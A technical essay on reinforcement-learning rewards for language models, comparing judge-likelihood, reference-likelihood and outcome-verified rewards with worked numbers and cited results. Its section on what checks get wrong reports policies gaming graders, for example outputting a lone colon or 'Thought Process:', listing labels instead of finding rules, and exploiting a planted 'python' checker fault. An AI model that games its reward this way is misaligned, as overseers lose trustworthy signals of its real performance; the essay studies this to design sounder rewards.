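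Gains in pass@N with many attempts have to come from unlikely proofs. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a theorem the model proves once in 512 attempts on average, pass@512 is 63%. Making the successful proofs 20% more probable raises pass@512 to 70%, but raises the success rate of a single attempt only from 0.20% to 0.23%. For a theorem the model proves half the time, pass@512 is already practically 100%.

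Their remedy, the *unlikeliness reward*, pays slightly less for a correct proof the more probable it is:

$$r = R\left[1 - b\left(1 - \frac{k}{G}\right)\right]$$

R is the result of Lean's check, G is the number of attempts, and b is 0.25. k is the proof's rank by probability, starting from 0 for the most probable attempt. If the most and least probable attempts in a group of four are correct, they receive rewards of 0.75 and 0.94, and the two wrong attempts receive 0. Measured against the group's average reward, the less probable proof is then reinforced more than one and a half times as strongly as the more probable one.

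He and colleagues also tried taking two or three training steps on each batch of attempts instead of one. GRPO limits how far each batch can raise an answer's probability, so once the likely proofs have hit the limit, further steps work on the unlikely ones. The table shows how many of the 9,600 theorems each version solved during training:

| Version | Steps per batch | Weight of KL penalty | Unlikeliness reward | Theorems solved |
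|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | – | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | No | 7,860 |
| More steps | 2 | 0.10 | No | 8,008 |
| More steps | 3 | 0.10 | No | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | Yes | 8,023 |
| Both | 2 | 0.10 | Yes | 8,065 |

The best version solved 358 more theorems than the untrained model, compared with 153 more for standard GRPO, but it differs from standard GRPO in three ways. The only two rows that differ solely in the unlikeliness reward use two steps per batch, and there the reward added 57 theorems. A separate run with only the larger KL penalty stopped pass@N from falling but barely raised it above the untrained model's level. The evidence that the reward works as intended is stronger than the theorem count alone, because the combined version also reversed the rank bias and became more likely to reinforce rare proofs. It slightly reduced accuracy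 when the model had only one or two attempts.

In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the combined recipe reached a pass@128 of 88.8% on the held-out theorems, compared with 87.5% for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version and 83.1% for the untrained model. On miniF2F, a standard test, DeepSeek's version scored slightly higher, at 51.2% against 50.6%. He and colleagues leave open whether any of these results carry over to models that write long chains of reasoning.

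A judge-likelihood reward would add to the rank bias. It gives correct answers a lower reward the less likely they are under the judge, which is the reverse of the unlikeliness reward, and a proof that is rare for the policy will often be rare for the judge too. Flipping the sign wouldn't work, though. The unlikeliness reward is safe only because it is multiplied by R, which is zero for every wrong proof. Without that factor, it would give the highest reward to the least probable text in the group, which is usually nonsense.

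*CoRPO* (2025) identifies a further problem with graded rewards, such as a judge's likelihood. GRPO reinforces failed attempts that merely beat their group's average, and the paper argues that this makes the policy settle on a few answers too early. It also cites evidence that only penalising wrong answers improves results at every number of attempts, whereas only reinforcing right answers reduces variety. Penalising wrong answers requires identifying them, and a low likelihood doesn't establish that an answer is wrong.

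### Rewarding a hint for the surprise it removes

Cross-Entropy Games include a score that doesn't punish an answer for being unexpected. Hongler and colleagues measure how useful a piece of information h is for a problem q with a known solution s by

$$\Delta_{\text{info}} = \log J(s \mid q, h) - \log J(s \mid q)$$

A hint's reward is how much it lowers the judge's surprisal at the solution. Suppose the problem is to find ad + bc with only one new multiplication, and the judge gives Karatsuba's solution a log-likelihood of −40. If the hint "multiply the sums a + b and c + d" raises this to −12, its reward is 28. The hint "try to be systematic" might raise it only to −39, for a reward of 1. The formula doesn't include the likelihood of the hint itself, so a strange hint gets a higher reward than a familiar one if it raises the solution's likelihood more.

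The obvious way to cheat is to put the solution in the hint. Limiting the hint's length, or banning phrases it shares with the solution, makes this harder. A false hint that happens to steer the judge towards the right solution scores as high as a true one. The method also needs a known solution, so it can't be used for questions that nobody has answered.

Hongler and Emil suggest a version without one, which values an article that claims to explain some phenomenon by how much its key idea lowers a model's surprisal at other articles. They also describe looking for an idea that makes several apparently unrelated documents more likely but is itself fairly unexpected given any one of them. For instance, giving a judge the claim that multiplication can beat n log n should lower its surprisal at the November result on the Fourier transform. This improves on measuring how expected the claim is,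 because documents that the policy did not write now count as evidence. But the quality of that evidence depends on how reliable the documents are. A popular conspiracy theory also lowers surprisal at the many documents written by its believers.

For originality, they propose sampling several continuations of a story, each with a middle and an end, keeping the coherent ones, and picking the one whose end is most surprising to a model given the beginning but not the middle. An analogous score for arguments would be log J(c | x, p) − log J(c | x), which is high when a conclusion was unexpected before the argument and expected after it. Both the October algorithm and a fluent false proof of something absurd would score well, which is a problem for arguments but not for stories, since stories don't have to be true.

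### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec found a way to use surprise that does favour the truth under certain assumptions. In his *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy used this idea to select a group's answer by choosing the one that is more popular than people predicted.

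One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. People who say yes predict many yes votes, and so do those who know the right answer, because they expect others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted.

To put numbers on this, suppose everyone agrees on how the vote would go in each of two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes, and if it isn't, 60% do. Before thinking about what they know themselves, people give the first world a probability of 0.7. Bayes' rule then fixes what each group predicts:

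| | Share of voters | Predicted "yes" | Predicted "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 60% | 83% | 17% |
| People who vote no | 40% | 71% | 29% |
| Average prediction | | 78% | 22% |
| Actual vote | | 60% | 40% |

The majority wrongly answers "yes", but "no" gets 40% of the vote where people predicted 22%, so the rule picks "no". Each person's prediction is a mixture of the vote shares in two possible worlds, 60% "yes" if Philadelphia is not the capital and 90% if it is, so the average prediction for "yes" can't fall below the actual 60%. The same reasoning would have favoured "yes" if Philadelphia had been the capital. Across the study's questions, which ranged from state capitals to skin lesions and art prices, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

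The proof assumes that people answer honestly and share a rough idea of how opinion would be divided in each possible world. It also assumes that some of them have evidence that makes an answer more common in the world where it is right than in worlds where it is wrong. The rule can fail if nobody knows anything about Pennsylvania, or if the people who know the capital don't realise that others are mistaken.

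With a language model, the simplest version is to sample many answers to a question and also ask the model what most people would say. On the question about cracking knuckles, a model might answer that nothing happens in 45% of samples but predict that only 15% of people would say so. The rule then picks the true answer even if arthritis is the most common answer in the samples. This makes the rule promising for correcting misconceptions, because informed writers often mention them. It's less promising for discoveries, because samples from one model aren't separate people with separate evidence, and before October 2026 no informed minority on fast multiplication existed for a model to learn from.

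The wider family of *peer prediction* methods rewards people according to how well their reports help to predict other people's reports. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a language model's likelihood. A reviewer's score depends on the probability the model assigns to another reviewer's text when given the first reviewer's text. In a second version, the model is also given a summary of the item under review, so restating the obvious adds little to the score. For machine-learning papers, human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. A surprising review can still score well if it helps to predict what another reviewer independently noticed. However, a mistake that both reviewers make can also raise their scores, because it makes each review a better predictor of the other.

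Turning the surprisingly popular rule into a training reward runs into a worse difficulty. Prelec's truth serum pays an answer the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, plus a separate payment for good predictions. In the Pennsylvania example, with his way of averaging the predictions, "no" earns about 0.65 and "yes" loses about 0.26. Now let the policy's samples be the votes and the judge's probabilities the predictions. The reward becomes

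$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log J(y \mid x)$$

which is the reward from on-policy distillation with its sign reversed. Its average is the KL divergence from the judge, so training would drive the policy away from the judge without regard to truth. If every sample gave the same absurd answer and the judge put its probability at 0.001, each would earn 6.9. Prelec's result assumes that the other voters answer honestly, but here one policy casts all the votes. The votes would have to come from models that the training doesn't change.

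## Likelihood rewards compared with outcome-verified rewards

The surprisingly popular rule can pick out a true answer that most voters reject, but only if some voters have evidence for it. An outcome-verified reward has no such condition, so the policy earns the full reward when Lean accepts its proof, its program passes the tests or its answer matches the key, even if every language model would have predicted something else. With a judge-likelihood reward, facts can affect the score only through the judge's training, which ended before the policy wrote its answer.

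In the earlier three-answer example, the policy starts with probabilities of 0.5 for the truth, 0.4 for a misconception and 0.1 for another mistake. Suppose an outcome check gives the truth a reward of 1 and the other two answers 0, with a KL penalty of β = 0.5. The optimum multiplies each starting probability by the exponential of r/β, where r is the answer's reward, so the truth gets a weight of 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and the others keep 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing by the sum gives the truth a probability of 0.88. With the judge's log-likelihood as the reward, it fell to 0.12. The rewards for the truth and the misconception differ by similar amounts, 1 under the check and 1.10 under the judge, but the truth gets the higher reward under the check and the misconception gets it under the judge.

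An outcome check multiplies the odds of any right answer against any wrong one by the same factor, e^(1/β), however unusual the right answer is, but it does much less to help the policy find that answer. If a policy gives the right answer once in a thousand samples, the optimum at β = 0.5 raises this only to 0.7%. About 99% of the policy's groups of eight samples will contain no right answer, and those groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

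### Scoring a known answer by its likelihood

Likelihood itself isn't the problem. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive a likelihood reward that equals a checked reward on average, and call the method VeriFree. Let the policy write some reasoning z and then an answer a, and suppose that a* is the only correct answer. The expected reward from checking for an exact match is

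$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(a^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

The indicator is zero for every answer except a*, so the only nonzero term in the sum is the probability of the reference answer. The program can compute this probability in one forward pass, without sampling an answer.

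Suppose reasoning about three pairs of legs raises the probability of "six" to 0.9. Sampling an answer and checking it would give a reward of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.9 every time, so the average is the same but there is less noise.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many fields. They compared VeriFree with a reward from a language model trained to decide whether an answer matches the reference. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the trained verifier. For each of the two smaller models, the scores under the two rewards were within half a point of each other.

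The identity holds only if there is a single correct string. If "6" and "six" are both right, a good checker credits both, while VeriFree credits only the wording in the answer key. Zhou and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. Wordings still compete, but the effect is milder because it can lower the reward for good reasoning without rewarding a false answer.

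### Variants of the reference-likelihood reward

Several other methods also score the reference answer but use different formulas. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes JEPO, and *NOVER* (2025) turns likelihoods into ranks. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the plain log-probability alongside JEPO, VeriFree and RLPR.

| Method | Reward for the reasoning z | Main effect of the change |
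|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | $\pi(a^* \mid x, z)$ | Equals an exact-match check on average |
| Log-probability | $\log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)$ | Still distinguishes between very small probabilities |
| JEPO | $\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \pi(a^* \mid x, z_i)$, shared by a group of n samples | One bad sample costs little if another is good |
| RLPR | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \pi(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_{<t})$ | One improbable token costs little |
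| NOVER | Rank within the group by the reference's perplexity, adjusted for the length of z | Only the order counts |

These choices can change which reasoning gets the higher reward. Suppose the reference has three tokens, whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 after one line of reasoning and 0.5 each after another. RLPR's average is higher for the first (0.60 against 0.50), while VeriFree's product is higher for the second (0.125 against 0.008), as is the log-probability. RLPR's tolerance of an improbable token helps if that token is a matter of phrasing, but hurts if it is a digit that determines whether the answer is correct.

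JEPO instead starts from the log of the policy's overall chance of giving the reference answer. Averaging the answer's log-probability across individual samples of reasoning underestimates this value. If the reference has a probability of 0.9 after one sample and 0.001 after another, the average log is −3.5, but the log of the average is −0.8. More samples bring JEPO's estimate closer to the true value.

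JEPO also trains the policy directly on the reference answer after every sampled line of reasoning, good or bad. Zhou and colleagues object that this teaches the policy to give answers that don't match its reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the reference answer is 6, the update still pushes the policy to write 6 next. VeriFree weights this part of the update by the probability of the reference answer given the reasoning, which is close to zero in such cases. But with VeriFree, the policy learns almost nothing from questions it has hardly any chance of answering correctly.

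On MATH, a set of competition problems, Tang and colleagues found that training with JEPO did about as well on test problems as training with rewards from Sympy, a program that recognises equivalent formulas. They still conclude that rewards from a good checker are better where one exists, because JEPO would have to sum over every equivalent answer to match them.

*NOVER* reports that its reward can fail in two ways. In some runs the reasoning grew into long, garbled text, and in others it shrank to little more than a keyword. Three additions made training stable: periodic updates that keep the scoring model close to the policy, a bonus for reasoning that is shorter and also makes the reference more likely, and no reward for badly formatted answers. The need for those updates is a reason for caution with judge-likelihood rewards, which normally use a frozen model.

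Known answers don't solve the problem of false premises either. *NOVER* includes a test in which some questions ask what a character thinks of a conversation they missed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with NOVER scored 23.4%, compared with 29.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. Fine-tuning gives the model examples of how to reject such questions, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen rejections the model already produces.

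### Checked answers and reference likelihoods on the same problems

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using two instruction-tuned models of 3 billion parameters. The table below shows the results for Llama on MATH, averaged over two runs. The checked reward required an exact match. The last column gives the model's perplexity on the reference answers.

| Training | Accuracy, greedy decoding | Accuracy, sampling at temperature 1 | Perplexity |
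|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |
| Checked answers | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Average token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

Under greedy decoding, all four rewards work about equally well. The likelihood rewards have a small but inconsistent lead. For Qwen, log-probability scored slightly below checked answers on a second set of mathematics problems (37.9% against 38.3%). When the models sample their answers, VeriFree matches the checked reward to one decimal place, as the identity implies, but log-probability loses almost seven points.

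The logarithm explains this loss. Suppose that after a certain kind of reasoning, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. A policy maximises the expected probability of the right answer by always choosing A, which makes it right 60% of the time. It maximises the expected log-probability by giving A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Answers sampled from that distribution are right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while greedy decoding still chooses A and is right 60% of the time. The log-probability reward therefore makes answers better calibrated but less accurate when sampled, which also explains its low perplexity.

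The results differ for long answers. The probability of a whole proof is so small that differences between samples nearly vanish. Models trained with VeriFree learned almost nothing from proofs, and Llama's perplexity on them stayed at 3.62. The log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04, but so did ordinary fine-tuning without any reasoning. Training with this reward also shortened the written reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. Before training, longer reasoning was already associated with a lower log-probability of the reference, so the reward favoured short reasoning. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse.

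JEPO eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers, after Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long. But for proofs, both groups measured success by the likelihood of the reference proof. A model could improve on that measure without writing correct proofs more often.

*GeneralThinker* also compares an outcome-verified reward with a reward based on the log-likelihood of the reference answer, using the same training data. Average accuracy on mathematics and science was nearly the same, at 31.48% and 31.49%, and on four general tests the likelihood reward scored higher, at 36.4% against 34.6%. So when the right answer is already known, using its likelihood as the reward loses little accuracy and may improve it.

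All these experiments score a known answer. Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of judge-likelihood rewards, which would train the same policy on the same checkable problems, once with a separate judge's likelihood as the reward and once with a check of whether the answer is correct. The nearest evidence comes from other learned scores, and it isn't encouraging. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, training with rewards from a model that scores reasoning steps lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%. In another, a policy began exploiting a frozen self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps.

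### What checks get wrong

Outcome checks also make many mistakes. The answer key may be wrong, as are 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. If the key repeats a popular misconception, both outcome-verified and reference-likelihood rewards will teach it to the model.

Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct ones, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. These programs hardly ever accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but on general science questions they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

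Test suites tend to have the opposite fault, because a program can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests don't cover. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests. Lean leaves less room for this fault. It certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but if someone translated the problem badly, the proof may establish something trivial.

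A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning. On one logic benchmark, policies had to find the rule behind a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted. Policies learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

When no program can compare the answers, developers often use a language model to judge whether they match. Such graders can be easy to fool. Some have approved a response consisting of a single colon, and in one training run 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". *NOVER* describes a policy that outlined only the first steps of a calculation, which the grader completed before marking the answer correct.

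In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a small trained verifier rated 27.5% of answers to medical questions correct when they came from a policy trained on that verifier's judgements. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 19.2% of the same answers, and GPT-4o accepted 17.2%.

How much harm an error does depends heavily on its kind. The next table applies several faulty checks to the three-answer example, all at β = 0.5:

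| Reward | Truth | Misconception | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Perfect check | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Check that errs at random 10% of the time | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Check that also accepts the misconception | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Key that contains the misconception instead of the truth | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Judge's log-likelihood | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

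Random errors do little damage. If a check accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, both at random, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

As long as J is positive, training still moves in the right direction. In one experiment, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed when 30% were wrong.

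Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are far more dangerous than errors it can't. Experimenters planted a fault in an arithmetic checker so that it rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the clean checker. A policy can also learn to trigger errors in a judge's likelihood, because they depend on how common a claim is and how it is worded, and the policy chooses both the claim and the wording. An error rate alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether a judge or an imperfect check makes the better reward.

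Judge-likelihood rewards remain attractive for the many prompts that have no outcome check, because the alternatives are usually other judgements from people or models, which also contain errors.

### Models that improve under random rewards

Accuracy can rise after training even when the reward carries no information about truth. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the true answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

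*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Under random rewards, clipping has a slight bias that strengthens habits already common in the model. Qwen often reasons by writing code, and its answers to these problems are more accurate when it does. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that use code rose from about 65% to over 90%.

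Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, that Qwen had seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8%. Qwen completed none of the problems on LiveMathBench, which was released after Qwen2.5.

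Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved accuracy on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. They also found that part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from formatting. The standard chat format lowers the base model's accuracy, and training mostly restored the accuracy it had without that format.

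*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that such training activates memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees, noting that its training problems don't appear among Qwen's listed sources. That is a weak reply to Wu and colleagues, whose evidence concerns the test problems. But memorisation may not fully explain the effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply with and without an accompanying mathematics instruction. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. Random tokens have no answer to remember, so the instruction seems to bring out behaviour that training can then strengthen.

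Whatever the mechanism, anyone who reports gains from a likelihood reward should also train with random rewards and test on new problems. Gorbett and Shirazi's judge with random weights was a control of this kind.

### Combining a check with a likelihood

The simplest way to combine the two is to add them. Let R be the result of the check, J(y | x) the judge's likelihood as before, and w a weight:

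$$r = R + w \log J(y \mid x)$$

In the three-answer example with w = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the true answer ends with a probability of 0.74, well above its starting point but below the 0.88 it reaches with the check alone. It keeps the higher reward only if w is below 0.91. If the judge gave it a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.2, w would have to be below 0.18. Since a log-likelihood has no lower limit, no fixed nonzero w can guarantee the higher reward to every true answer that the judge finds unlikely.

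Checking the outcome first avoids this. Zhong and colleagues do so, and use a likelihood reward based on the known answer as a fallback. The policy writes several solutions while seeing that answer, and the method stores the one that makes the answer most likely. During training, if any attempt in a group succeeds, the reward depends only on the outcome. If all of them fail, the reward measures how much each attempt's reasoning raises the likelihood of the rest of the stored solution. On DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 70.7% with this method and 68.4% without the likelihood reward. Adding the two rewards together gave 69.9%, which is close enough to 70.7% that the difference may be chance.

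Zhong and colleagues' fallback works because it still uses the known answer. The judge's likelihood of the policy's own answer would be a poor substitute. When every attempt has failed the check, the attempt with the highest likelihood under the judge is probably the most common mistake, and rewarding it would reinforce it.

A judge's likelihood is safer as a bonus for answers that have already passed verification. It could then favour the more readable of two correct proofs without ever rewarding a false one. However, this reduces the variety of solutions, because it reverses the bonus for unlikely correct ones.

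Checks can also help when they cover only part of the data. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that rewarded a policy's majority answer only if Lean could prove it. For one model this gave an average of 35.4% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6% for training on the true answers. In another study, true labels for a deliberately chosen 20% of the problems kept majority-vote training from collapsing, but labels for a random 20% did not. Someone training on a judge's likelihood could likewise use a limited number of checks on the questions where the policy and the judge disagree.

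### The four rewards side by side

| | Judge-likelihood | Policy's own likelihood | Reference-likelihood | Outcome-verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the score | The policy's answer | The policy's answer | A known answer, after the policy's reasoning | The policy's final answer, program or proof |
| Where truth enters | The judge's training | The policy's earlier training | The known answer | The key, tests or proof checker |
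| Common misconception | High reward if the judge expects it | High reward if the policy is confident in it | Low reward for reasoning that leads to it, unless the reference repeats it | No reward, unless the check wrongly accepts it |
| Surprising truth | Low reward | Low reward, unless the policy is already confident in it | High reward for reasoning that leads to it, if it is the reference | Full reward, if the policy finds it and the check recognises it |
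| Where it can be used | Any prompt | Any prompt | Questions with a known answer, preferably a short one | Mathematics, code, formal proofs and questions with a short known answer |
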